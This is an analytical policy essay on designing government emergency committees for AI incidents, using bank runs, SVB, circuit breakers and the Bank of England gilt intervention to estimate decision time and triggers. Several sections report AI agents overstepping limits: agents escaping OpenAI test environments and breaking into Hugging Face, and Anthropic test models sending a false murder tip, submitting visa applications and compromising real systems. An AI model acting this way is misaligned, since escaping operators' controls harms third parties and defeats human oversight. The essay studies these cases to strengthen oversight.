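# Designing government bodies that can respond quickly to sudden AI incidents

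## Sudden AI incidents and what the financial record can show

An AI incident is an event in which the behaviour, misuse or failure of an AI system causes harm or creates an imminent risk of it. Governments usually deal with new technology through consultations, legislation and lawsuits, which take months or years, but some AI incidents require a response within days. An official may learn on a Friday afternoon that an AI system is breaking into companies' computers, or that a model still in testing can do something dangerous that nobody expected. Ministers may then have to choose before Monday between ordering a shutdown, warning the public and waiting for better information. The design problem is to set up, ahead of time, a body that can make such a choice. This is usually a standing committee, which has fixed members and a fixed remit and can meet at once.

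In May 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) still listed a suitable emergency response plan for governments among about 400 open research questions. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt AI development, but governments without that aim also need such a plan. Real cases have occurred since then, and they differ in what a government could usefully do about them.

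### Control incidents, misuse and capability jumps

In July 2026, an AI agent, a system that acts on its own to pursue a goal, escaped from a closed environment where OpenAI was testing some of its most advanced models. It reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this on a Tuesday, the week after the break-in, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026). It happened again over a weekend in September. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security upgrades since July had not been enough and that the company paused training for a second time.

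These are control incidents, a term that has had an official US definition since October 2026. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, defines a control incident as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to set the scope of the task or keep humans in charge. The operator's limits may be explicit or implicit, and the actions count even if they affect nobody outside the company. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent, so the definition excludes cases where an agent obeys a malicious instruction planted in its input (prompt injection).

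The same document defines a near miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. The term also applies to AI incidents in general. The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target. The Hugging Face break-in was both. An agent that made unauthorised payments or moved machinery without authorisation would cause a control incident that involved no hacking. The guidance is voluntary, so companies do not have to follow its definitions.

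Misuse by people is a different problem because people pick the target and the AI system makes their work easier. Switching off one model may achieve little if the attackers can move to another. In late November 2026, a cyberattack forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that there was evidence AI had assisted the attack, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He added that November had brought more AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined, though that count depends a good deal on the definition of "assisted".

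A capability jump is a sudden rise in what AI models can do that creates a risk before any harm has occurred. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They had already told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. A shutdown order would have done little, since the weaknesses lie in the mathematics and have always existed. The affected cryptography has to be replaced, and the two companies expect the work on their own systems to continue into the first half of 2027.

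Official definitions fit the cryptographic finding badly. In May 2026, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed two categories on behalf of NIST, one for attacks on AI systems and one for "AI-induced incidents", in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system caused harm. The finding belongs in neither, because nobody had attacked an AI system and no harm had followed. It is also hard to call it a control incident or a near miss, since both involve agents escaping their operator's limits. A committee that copied its remit from these texts would have had no clear grounds to meet about the finding.

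Officials also won't always know at the start which kind of incident they are dealing with. To the victim, an AI agent attacking a server looks much the same whether it has exceeded its operator's limits, is being used by a criminal or is following a planted instruction. The committee has to be able to meet before anyone has established the cause.

### What a committee needs before the call comes

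Four elements of the design recur throughout. The trigger is the condition for convening the committee or using one of its powers, and may be a fixed number or a judgement. The mandate is what the committee must achieve and is accountable for. Information flows are the channels through which it receives facts. Legal powers are the orders it can give and who must follow them.

In a case like the July break-in, somebody in government has to decide that an escaped agent is serious enough to call in ministers. The ministers then need to know whether their job is to protect one company, everyone connected to the internet or the country's lead in AI, because those aims can conflict. They also need the developer's logs, which are on the developer's computers, and a law that lets them stop the test if the developer wants to keep it running. If any one of these is missing, the others may be of little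 use. For example, people cannot use a power to halt a training run if they do not know that the run exists.

The government bodies now responsible for AI are new. In the United States, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the force had 120 days after adopting its charter to answer how the government should handle the technology. In the United Kingdom, Lord Vallance chairs the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which dates from July 2026, when the Cabinet Office published *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the companies that provide general-purpose AI models.

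No government body for AI incidents has a long history of emergencies to learn from. In October, the UK government acknowledged in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that a major incident involving AI agents could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are set up to handle. In the United States, more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on the subject in May. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises the resulting report, which covers gaps in preparedness and lists future work, including clarifying how model developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility. Anyone designing a committee now has to draw on experience from another field.

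### How banks fail and how governments step in

Depositors can withdraw their money from a bank at any time, but the bank has lent most of it out for years as mortgages and business loans and keeps only enough cash for an ordinary day. A bank run begins when many depositors try to withdraw at the same time. Withdrawals then lead to more withdrawals, because the bank pays people in the order they arrive. Anyone who suspects that others are about to withdraw has good reason to get there first, even if they think the bank is sound.

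Suppose a bank has £10 million in cash and £90 million in loans, and owes its depositors £92 million. The £8 million difference is its capital, which belongs to the owners. Depositors now withdraw £30 million. Cash covers the first £10 million, and the bank has to raise the other £20 million by selling loans quickly, at perhaps 80% of their value. It therefore sells £25 million of loans to get £20 million, and its capital drops to £3 million. A further £20 million of withdrawals costs it another £5 million in the same way, and the bank now owes £2 million more than it owns.

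At the start this bank was illiquid. Its assets were worth more than its debts, but it could not turn those assets into cash in time. By the end it was insolvent, with debts greater than its assets. Officials need to know which problem they face, since an illiquid bank needs a loan and an insolvent one needs someone to absorb a loss. They often cannot tell at the time, because the value of the loans the bank has made depends on how fast it has to sell them, which depends partly on what the officials do.

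The lender of last resort, normally the central bank, helps an illiquid bank by lending it cash and taking its loans as collateral, so that the bank need not sell them in a hurry. The classic rule, which the journalist Walter Bagehot set out in 1873, is to lend freely, against good collateral, at a high rate of interest. Deposit insurance works earlier, by guaranteeing to repay each depositor up to a limit. This removes the reason to run for depositors below the limit, but not for those above it. A bank that is beyond saving goes through resolution, in which a public authority takes it over, sells it or winds it up in an orderly way. Officials prefer to do this between Friday's close and Monday's opening. All these protections create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else is expected to bear the loss.

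The distinction between illiquidity and insolvency has a rough counterpart in AI. After an agent escapes, the fault may lie in the test environment, which engineers can repair before they restart, or in what the model tends to do when it gets the chance, which a stronger enclosure would not change. OpenAI repaired its test security after July and had another escape in September. Either fault could explain that sequence, so a committee deciding whether a company may resume would have to do so without being sure which one was responsible.

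### Why finance, and where the comparison strains

In both banking and AI, the private firm learns of a problem before the government does. A bank's managers see withdrawals before any supervisor does, and Anthropic and OpenAI knew about the cryptographic weaknesses before reporting them to the government. Failure also spreads in both fields. Banks lend to one another and own similar assets, so one bank's collapse causes losses at others and frightens their depositors. The same AI model may run inside thousands of businesses, and an attack method that works once can work again within minutes.

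Finance differs from other possible models because officials have repeatedly had to decide the fate of private firms within hours, and other people have then investigated how they did it. Chatham House, a London policy institute, compares three earlier emergencies as guides for AI: the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. WannaCry, which infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, looks closest in subject. But private firms led the first response, and an independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a domain name. By then, some British hospital trusts had shut down their own systems because they "had not received central advice early enough". The attack offers useful evidence about communication, but little about when a committee should use force of law. In the pandemic, the World Health Organization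 had no means of enforcement, and national governments mostly improvised.

Chatham House attributes the response to the financial crisis to four conditions: the harm fell on all major economies at once, institutions with the right expertise already existed, people understood the cause, and emergency powers concentrated authority in a few hands. For AI, it therefore recommends building technical institutes and agreeing on frameworks beforehand, because crises speed up existing procedures and rarely create new ones. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the confident phrasing suggests. If all four conditions held at once, we cannot tell from this case which of them mattered. The claim that people understood the cause also seems somewhat overstated. By the institute's own account, the reforms that followed brought in more data reporting and early-warning systems, which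 suggests that officials had been short of both.

At least two of the conditions look doubtful for AI. An incident may affect only one country or one company's customers, and its cause may stay in dispute for weeks.

The remedies also differ. A bank run is driven largely by people's expectations about each other, so a believable promise of money can end it, sometimes before the authorities have paid out anything. An announcement won't stop an AI agent that is already loose or keep attackers from using a technique they already have. Financial experience with calming statements and guarantees will therefore carry over less well than experience with gathering facts, reaching a decision and finding the legal authority for it.

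### How far to trust the record

Inquiries by parliaments and by the US Congress are usually the fullest accounts, because they can call witnesses and publish internal documents. They are also political. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created after the 2008 crisis, ended in 2011 with a majority report and two dissents, all based on the same investigation. Regulators' reviews of their own work tend to appear sooner and draw on confidential files, but they are not independent. Audit bodies such as the US Government Accountability Office and Britain's National Audit Office are more independent, but they mostly examine whether officials followed procedure and looked after public money, and less often whether the policy was wise.

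Court judgments are the best evidence on whether a legal power existed, since both sides have argued the point, but they come years late and cover only what somebody chose to sue over. Memoirs contain things that are missing from the files, such as options that officials dropped before anyone wrote them down. Ben Bernanke, Henry Paulson and Timothy Geithner, who led the American response to the 2008 financial crisis, each published a memoir in which he defends what he did.

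All of these share some weaknesses. The writers know which bank failed, so a warning that was one of dozens at the time looks obvious afterwards. Nobody can rerun the weekend with a different decision, so it remains unclear whether a rescue prevented a disaster or merely cost a great deal. Chatham House itself calls the success of the 2008 response disputed, and counts it a success largely because of the reforms that followed, which is a separate question from whether the emergency decisions were right. The cases are few and differ from one another. They are also skewed towards failures, since a supervisor who quietly fixes a bank's problems in time seldom prompts an inquiry. The British government's October plan to examine how AI near misses might be identified and reported is an attempt to avoid the same gap in the AI record.

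These faults weaken some findings more than others. Judging whether officials should have saved a bank requires guessing what would have happened otherwise. But investigators can use emails, minutes and statutes to establish whether officials had the bank's deposit figures on Saturday morning, or discovered on Sunday night that they lacked a power they had counted on. People who still disagree about the rescue can often agree on these facts, so such findings deserve more weight in designing an AI committee.

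## Working out how much time there is to act

Before choosing a committee's members or powers, a designer needs a rough idea of how many hours it will have to act. With three weeks, a committee can take evidence and argue with lawyers, but with one night it has to rely on people who already have the authority to commit their institutions and on orders drafted months earlier. A wrong guess in either direction does harm. For example, a committee built for overnight decisions gives up consultation it might have had time for.

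One way to estimate how much time there is to act is to split an emergency into four intervals. The first, from onset to detection, lasts until someone responsible for the system notices that something is wrong. The second, from detection to notification, ends when the news reaches a public body that can act on it. The third, from notification to decision, is the time that body takes to choose a response. The fourth, from decision to effect, lasts until the response has a practical effect, for example when a company switches off a model or engineers install a patch.

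The designer then estimates a deadline, measured from onset, after which action would no longer prevent most of the harm. The committee gets whatever the other intervals leave over:

time to decide = deadline − (onset to detection + detection to notification + decision to effect)

Suppose an escaped AI agent will have spread too far to recall after 72 hours. The developer takes 30 hours to notice the escape and another 12 to reach the government, and cloud companies need 10 hours to carry out an order. That leaves the committee 20 hours to decide. If the developer instead takes 60 hours to notice, these steps take 82 hours in total, and no committee could meet fast enough to act in time. In that case, money is better spent on detection than on a faster committee.

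The time available to act is easy to calculate once the inputs are known, but the start of an emergency is often debatable, and a single emergency can require several decisions with different deadlines. The run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows both problems, and investigators have timed parts of it to the minute.

### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was the 16th largest bank in the United States, and its customers were mostly technology start-ups and their investors. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured. On Wednesday 8 March, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion from investors. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, uninsured depositors took this as a sign of distress and began withdrawing their money the next day.

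The announcement is the better starting point for measuring an emergency response, because money began leaving faster than the bank could replace it only after that. The onset could be dated much earlier, to when rising interest rates cut the value of the bank's securities, and supervisors had been criticising the bank since 2021. The bank had some control over when it made the announcement. People interviewed by the Federal Reserve's inspector general thought that it should have announced completed actions instead of intentions (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023).

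On Thursday morning, Silicon Valley Bank was still reporting stable deposits to its supervisors. They knew of outflows by late afternoon and of a run by the evening, according to Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision (Saphir, 2023, *TIMELINE-Silicon Valley Bank and Fed supervisors*). California's bank regulator, the DFPI (2023), counted about $42 billion in withdrawal requests within eight hours. That is more than $5 billion an hour, and a quarter of all deposits. The bank ended the day with a cash balance of about minus $958 million, as Hewlett (2023) told the Senate on the regulator's behalf.

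Between Thursday evening and Friday morning, the bank told supervisors that it expected customers to withdraw over $100 billion more on Friday. Together with Thursday's withdrawals, that would have taken about 86% of its deposits in two days. The bank had no means of paying, so supervisors effectively had until the start of business to act.

The Federal Reserve warned the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks, on Thursday evening. By that night the only question was whether to close the bank on Friday morning or Friday evening, according to the speech *Game's the Same, Just Got More Fierce*. California's regulator closed it at 11:15 a.m. on Friday (Government Accountability Office, *Preliminary Review of Agency Actions Related to March 2023 Bank Failures*, 2023). Officials therefore had one night between notification and decision.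 The closure stopped withdrawals immediately.

Several SVB customers could not pay their staff that week, and some companies sold their claims on the bank at 90 cents on the dollar to make payroll. Several payroll firms also banked there, so wages arrived late at companies that had never been SVB customers. Depositors at other banks were also frightened. Signature Bank, in New York, lost 20% of its deposits on Friday, according to Gruenberg (2023), *Statement by FDIC Chairman Martin J. Gruenberg*. The FDIC learned late that afternoon that Signature was overdrawn, and in the evening that it might fail.

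By then officials instead had to decide whether to protect everyone with money in the two banks. The time for that decision started on Friday, and they had longer than they did for closing SVB because a weekend was coming.

### What a weekend is worth

Most bank branches and stock exchanges close from Friday evening to Monday morning, and the systems that settle large payments between American banks also shut for most of the weekend. Frightened customers can still log in, but they can't move large sums out. A bank's position on Sunday is therefore much the same as on Friday night, and an analysis that officials began on Saturday is still current when they use it. The reopening also sets a fixed deadline that everyone knows, which makes it hard for officials to delay a decision.

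In March 2023 officials needed nearly all of that time. On Saturday, staff at the Federal Reserve and the FDIC began preparing the case for a guarantee. At 8:15 that evening the FDIC started offering SVB to buyers, with bids due at 3:30 p.m. on Sunday, Washington time, which gave them less than 20 hours to examine a bank with some $209 billion in assets. The FDIC got one valid bid, which was too expensive under its rules, and two others that the bidders' boards had not approved.

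Staff had been working on the guarantee while the sale was being attempted, so there was still time to approve it that weekend after the sale failed. After votes at both agencies, the Treasury Secretary approved full protection for depositors at 5:56 p.m. on Sunday, and the announcement followed 19 minutes later. It was then 7:15 on Monday morning in Tokyo, where the stock exchange opens at nine. The FDIC reopened both banks under its own control on Monday.

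Designers should not assume that a financial crisis will always leave officials a weekend to act. SVB failed in the middle of a working day and, as a speaker at a Brookings (2024) event put it, "Couldn't even make it into the weekend, which is unusual." According to *Game's the Same, Just Got More Fierce*, whether the run took six hours or six days made little difference to SVB but a great deal to the FDIC, which had to deal with the failed bank. Gruenberg blamed the ease of moving deposits and social media's ability to amplify a panic. So even in finance, the field with the best-known pause, officials had the weekend for only one of their two decisions.

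### The AI incidents of 2026

The AI cases look very different when divided in the same way. On 18 July, an Anthropic model under test sent Philadelphia's police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. The company discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Detection took 72 days and notification another 9. Little harm followed because the police system marked the tip as spam and investigators never saw it, but the police still called the delay unacceptable. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) finds at least three separate clocks in this episode.

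Another Anthropic test model sent 20 visa applications to the US State Department through its public website, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic discovered them in late September and told the department on 8 October. The department had processed none of them, and its systems were not compromised. According to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), the activity had stopped before the company reported it.

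The White House's Super Intelligence Force responded on the same day that Anthropic contacted it. It demanded full disclosure to the public and help for anyone affected, and told all AI companies that reporting incidents was "not optional". Anthropic published an account late on Friday 9 October. The apparent turnaround of about a day is a little misleading. Curi and colleagues note that the statement left penalties and enforcement unclear, and the company was already cooperating. The task force held its first formal meeting only on 15 October, when it put one of its leaders in charge of building a reporting system (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its 120-day clock runs out on 12 February 2027.

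Late detection was not new. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its most powerful models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog that the earliest of the three incidents dated from April, about three months before. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs in response to OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face little more than a week earlier. Finding the incidents therefore took only days, but most of the three months had passed before anyone looked.

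Capability jumps differ because the developer may measure the danger before anyone is harmed. Anthropic had warned about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model and held it back from wide release. By 5 May Kevin Hassett, a senior White House adviser, was saying that the government had "scrambled an all of government effort" to coordinate testing first. Three days later Bloomberg reported a draft order to bring AI companies into federal cyber defence, which was still unsigned about a week after Hassett spoke. These dates come from S2i2's *From Frontier Models to Frontline Networks* (2026), a government IT contractor's blog post summarising press reports, so they deserve some caution. They suggest that the response took weeks, and the government had that time because Anthropic held the model back.

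In June the government moved much faster. On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released a public version, Fable 5, with safeguards against misuse for hacking. The government had helped test it and approved the release, a person close to the company told the Miami Herald. By late Friday, three days after the release, the company had shut off both Fable 5 and the newer Mythos 5 for everyone because the Commerce Department had barred it from supplying them to any foreign national, Fortune (2026) reported.

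The department acted quickly partly because of the kind of order it used. Its export control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, said such a letter needs no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review licence applications, according to S&P Global. But the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, and the company said it had no choice but to cut off all users. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding.

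Carrying out the decision takes longer for the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December. Repairs are due to run into the first half of 2027, so the interval from decision to effect could be as long as seven months, compared with 19 minutes for the bank guarantee. That figure covers only two companies' systems, and many other organisations depend on the same kind of protection.

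The table puts the cases side by side, leaving a dash where it gives no figure.

| Case | Onset to detection | Detection to notification | Notification to decision | Decision to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing SVB, March 2023 | Hours | Hours | One night | Immediate |
| Protecting depositors at SVB and Signature | Hours | Hours | About two days | 19 minutes to the announcement; banks open on Monday |
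| False police tip | 72 days | 9 days | – | Police system had already filtered it out |
| Visa applications | About four months for the one in May, up to two for those in August | About ten days | Same day | About a day to publication; activity had already stopped |
| Break-ins disclosed on 30 July | Up to about three months | – | – | – |
| Mythos, spring 2026 | Before wide release | – | Weeks; testing under way by 5 May, order unsigned | – |
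| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Before release | Government took part in testing of Fable 5 | At most three days after release | Within the same three days |
| Cryptographic weaknesses | During testing, before any harm | Private warning before 5 December | – | Up to seven months |

### Planning without a closing bell

AI incidents have no equivalent of the weekend market close, which gives financial authorities time to decide. AI agents work through the night, and an attacker may prefer a holiday, when fewer people are watching. A committee's information may be wrong within hours, so it has to either decide faster than its financial counterpart or find a way to keep the situation from changing while it decides.

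Temporarily switching off the system is the closest equivalent to closing a market. The June order showed that a company can do this within days at most when it runs the model on its own computers, and OpenAI created its own pause when it stopped training in September. Pauses work less well against misuse, and they don't work at all on copies that people have already downloaded, because no company controls those. The time from decision to effect therefore depends on where the model is running and who can stop it, so a designer can't use a single figure for all AI incidents.

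A pause also has drawbacks. SVB's closure stopped the run but kept customers from paying their staff. Businesses that rely on a paused model would face similar trouble, so a committee that gains a weekend by pausing a model will be under pressure to end the pause.

Detection is a harder problem. Detecting the police tip took 72 of the 81 days between the event and the call, so a committee that met within a minute of the call would have made almost no difference to the total. Philadelphia's police were badly placed to help because, although they received the tip on the first night, it came through a public web form and they did not know that an AI model had written it. Anthropic's own records revealed that. A bank has to check its cash every evening, and every withdrawal reduces the amount there, but nothing similar forces an AI company to read its logs.

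AI incidents don't always take months to notice. The cases that stayed hidden did so partly because they caused little visible damage. An attack that shut down a hospital would be noticed within minutes, although it might take much longer to establish that AI was involved. But incidents without visible damage can still be harmful. If an agent copied confidential data, or copied itself to another computer, the victim might not notice, and most of the deadline could have passed by the time of the call. Detecting such incidents sooner would help more than making the committee faster.

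Officials seem to have more time after a capability jump, because the developer can keep the discovery private, but only until someone else makes the same discovery, and nobody knows when that will be. Anthropic and OpenAI found cryptographic weaknesses separately, which suggests that another group could do so too. Publicity can also shorten the time available, much as SVB's own announcement started the run on the bank, so it makes sense to have repairs under way before the public hears about the discovery.

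The formula is useful here because officials can easily overestimate how much time they have. If replacing the affected cryptography takes seven months and a hostile group could find the same weakness in six, the decision is already a month late on the day the government hears about the weakness. Officials may still need several days to check the finding and choose whom to warn. If they wait for the danger to become visible, the repair will start far too late.

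These cases suggest the committee should be able to work at two speeds. For an escaped agent or an attack in progress, it would be reasonable to plan for only one night between the call and the decision, as at SVB. For a capability jump, the committee can probably take a few days, provided it starts the slow work of repair early. The one-night figure is based on a single bank and on what agents can do, since none of the AI cases in the table clearly forced a government to decide overnight. But even with direct access to the bank, SVB's supervisors had less than a day between a report of stable deposits and the run.

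In a real incident, the only time officials need that they will know for certain is when they were told. The estimated date of onset is likely to get earlier as the developer searches its records. Anthropic's July review found an incident from April, and the visa applications the company found in September went back to May. Officials should therefore ask early how far back the developer has looked, because the answer affects how much of the deadline has already passed.

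## Choosing the triggers for emergency action

A committee can lose most of its time before it first meets if nobody has a duty to act on the news. A trigger creates that duty in advance. A fixed trigger is a number or listed event that anyone can check, while a judgement trigger leaves officials to decide whether the situation is bad enough. The law often sets the standard for that judgement in a phrase, such as "unusual and exigent circumstances" for the Federal Reserve's emergency lending under section 13(3), or "failing or likely to fail" for a European bank. Finance has used both kinds of trigger long enough to show how each goes wrong.

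### Circuit breakers on the stock market

A circuit breaker stops all trading when share prices fall by a set amount in a day. US exchanges adopted the first ones in 1988, after the Dow Jones index lost 22.6% in one day. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index is 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day. The 15-minute halts do not apply after 3:25 p.m.

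In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the 7% breaker stopped trading on four days within two weeks. On 16 March it did so one second after the market opened, faster than any committee could have acted. More than 9,000 securities stopped trading each time, and every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the halt ending. In the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), the exchanges and their advisers from trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, also found them effective. However, both groups were judging a mechanism that exchanges run, and nobody knows how those days would have gone without it.

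It took the exchanges much longer to find the right level. The 1988 rules set the triggers in index points, and the first trigger of 250 points then equalled a 12% fall. As the index rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage fall. By October 1997, when a breaker fired for the first time, the exchanges had raised the trigger to 350 points, but that was only a 4.54% fall. The index had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. A second breaker closed the market for the day less than an hour later. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the exchanges, concluded that the thresholds were much too low.

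The exchanges then switched to percentages, starting at 10%. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% in a quarter of an hour and recovered within minutes, without triggering the breaker. The present levels, set in 2012, are a compromise between a threshold that was too low and one that was too high.

A fixed trigger can also change the behaviour it measures. Investors who expect a trading halt may rush to sell before it, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) found, both in a mathematical model and in trading data, that prices become much more volatile as a market nears the threshold.

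China is the usual example of the magnet effect. Its circuit breaker paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day at 7%. In January 2016 the main index fell 7% on a Monday and again that Thursday, and the regulator suspended the breaker. *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (Lee and Shen, 2016) reports that the regulator said the breaker had done more harm than good. Not every study of the Chinese data finds a magnet effect, and the MWCB Working Group found none in the United States at the 7% or 13% thresholds. On 11 March 2020, the US index fell as much as 6.07% but did not reach 7%. The US evidence covers only a handful of days, however. Chen has also asked whether the American market needed to stop so often during a large economic shock, according to MIT Sloan.

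### Bank capital ratios

Prompt corrective action is a system of fixed triggers for intervening in troubled banks. Critics had accused American regulators of acting too late in the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, so in 1991 Congress took away some of their discretion. Regulators must sort banks into five categories by how much capital they have, and take stricter steps as a bank moves down. Under the rules in force after the 2008 crisis, a bank with capital below 4% of its assets was undercapitalised and had to produce a plan to restore its capital. At 2% or less, regulators generally had to close the bank within 90 days. Regulators also used ratios that weighted assets by risk.

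The system did badly in its first big test. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the bottom three categories and 270 of them failed, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). All 270 failures caused losses to the deposit insurance fund, and the median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets. Nearly half of these banks had been undercapitalised for no more than two quarters when they failed. Another 25 banks failed without reaching the trigger.

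Losses might have been higher without the rule, so these figures don't prove that it was useless. Banks that skipped the process lost a similar share of their assets, but they were generally larger, which makes the two groups hard to compare. Trouble with a bank's loans, earnings or management usually shows up before its capital falls, and by the time the capital ratio reaches the trigger, it may be too late to save the bank. GAO tested other indicators and found that measures of loan quality and available cash helped predict failure, including at banks that the capital trigger had missed.

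SVB had the same problem in a more extreme form. At the end of 2022, its parent company had a capital ratio of 12%, above the average for companies its size, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024). The run came about ten weeks later. A trigger based on capital would not have helped, because the danger came from the bank's uninsured deposits and how it managed its cash and interest rate risk.

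Regulators did not fill the gap with their own judgement. More than 80% of the banks that failed in the earlier crisis had been on a regulator's watch list, for over a year on average, yet in many cases regulators took no enforcement action or acted only in the final days. SVB had about three times as many open supervisory concerns as the average bank in its group. The Federal Reserve began an informal enforcement action in July 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed the following March. Under its procedures, examiners were supposed to consider the number of open concerns, but there was no set threshold for action.

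Federal Reserve officials defended this vagueness to GAO, arguing that more specific criteria would leave examiners little room for judgement about new risks. FDIC officials said the warning signs of past crises might not be relevant in the next one. Both objections are reasonable, and they apply with more force to AI, which has fewer past crises to learn from. But they are reasons to add judgement to a fixed minimum, and SVB's examiners had to use their judgement without one. GAO recommended that Congress add triggers based on factors other than capital. Congress had not done so by February 2026, and in August the Federal Reserve was still reviewing its procedures.

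### The Bank of England's gilt purchases

The Bank of England had no numerical trigger for emergency action in September 2022. British pension funds had been investing through funds that borrow to hold more long-dated government bonds, known as gilts. When gilt prices fall, these funds must raise cash from the pension schemes or sell gilts. If many sell at once, prices fall further and force more sales. A gilt's yield, the return it offers a new buyer, rises as its price falls, so officials watched for rising yields.

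On Friday 23 September the government announced its growth plan, and long-term yields rose by 0.3 percentage points. Fund managers told the Bank that they would be in difficulty if this continued. On Monday, 30-year yields rose by about another 0.5 points. If the managers' warnings were accurate, they would have to sell at least £50 billion of long-dated gilts quickly, in a market that normally traded £12 billion a day. These details come from a letter to Parliament by the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, Cunliffe (2022).

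Yields dropped on Tuesday morning. That afternoon the Bank's executives briefed the Financial Policy Committee, which is responsible for spotting threats to the financial system. By evening yields were 0.67 percentage points above their morning level, and fund managers warned that several funds would probably have to start winding up the next day. Staff designed an intervention overnight and consulted the committee on Wednesday morning, and the Bank announced before noon that it would buy gilts. Thirty-year yields fell by more than one percentage point that day.

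From the start, the Bank limited its purchases to £5 billion of long-dated gilts each weekday and promised to stop on 14 October. In the first six auctions it bought only £3.7 billion of the £10.4 billion that sellers offered. Fund managers then reported that the heaviest selling would come in the final week, so on 10 October the Bank doubled the daily limit, and on the 11th it added gilts whose payments rise with inflation, as Cunliffe (2022) explained in a second letter. It stopped on 14 October as promised. It had bought £19.3 billion of gilts out of an authorised £100 billion, according to HM Treasury's *Letter from the Chancellor of the Exchequer to the Governor* (2022).

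Judgement worked here because officials had information that market prices didn't contain. Yields could reach 5% whether or not funds were about to collapse, and only the fund managers could tell the Bank that they were. But the episode only partly supports relying on judgement. The largest daily rise in 30-year yields since 2000 had been 0.29 points, so a rule set at that record would have triggered a meeting of the Financial Policy Committee by Monday at the latest, a day before the Bank briefed it. The Bank's executives had been discussing the market since the weekend, so the delay may have done little harm. This account also comes from the Bank itself, as Cunliffe wrote it while defending the decision to Parliament.

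### Meeting early and acting later

An emergency body can set a lower trigger for meeting than for using its powers. On all four days in March 2020, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators before the index had fallen 7%. The futures exchange in Chicago relied on that call because it stopped its own trading manually, about a minute after each breach. In a rule change filed with the SEC, the exchanges also committed to reviewing the mechanism after any 5% fall, which is too small to stop trading.

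The bar for convening an AI committee should be low, because a missed call can use up the whole night the committee has for its decision, while an unnecessary one only wastes a few people's evening. Convening triggers should also be mostly fixed, since a junior official with incomplete information may hesitate to disturb a minister. Any member should still be able to call a meeting without a trigger, in case the list of triggers doesn't cover the danger.

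The committee should have to make a judgement and give its reasons before using strong powers. An order to switch off a widely used model does damage of its own, and no metric yet available for AI is reliable enough to trigger one automatically. Automatic triggers suit only steps that are brief, easy to reverse and needed faster than people can confer. For example, a developer can program its systems to cut an agent's internet connection when the agent contacts a forbidden address, much like a 15-minute trading halt. This kind of trigger belongs in the company's own systems.

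A low threshold does not help if people can ignore it, as the banks' watch lists showed. Since August 2023, FDIC examiners have had to consider enforcement action when a bank leaves a serious concern uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle, and they must justify in writing any recommendation not to act. Under this rule, examiners would have had to consider action against Signature Bank as early as 2019. An AI committee could adopt the same practice and record a decision by a set hour after each trigger, even if it decides to do nothing.

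### How sure officials need to be

Once the committee is meeting, it has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough for a particular step. Let p be the probability of the harm if officials do nothing and L the loss it would cause. Let r be the share of that loss the step would avert, and C the cost of the step. Acting saves p × r × L on average, so the committee should act if

p × r × L > C

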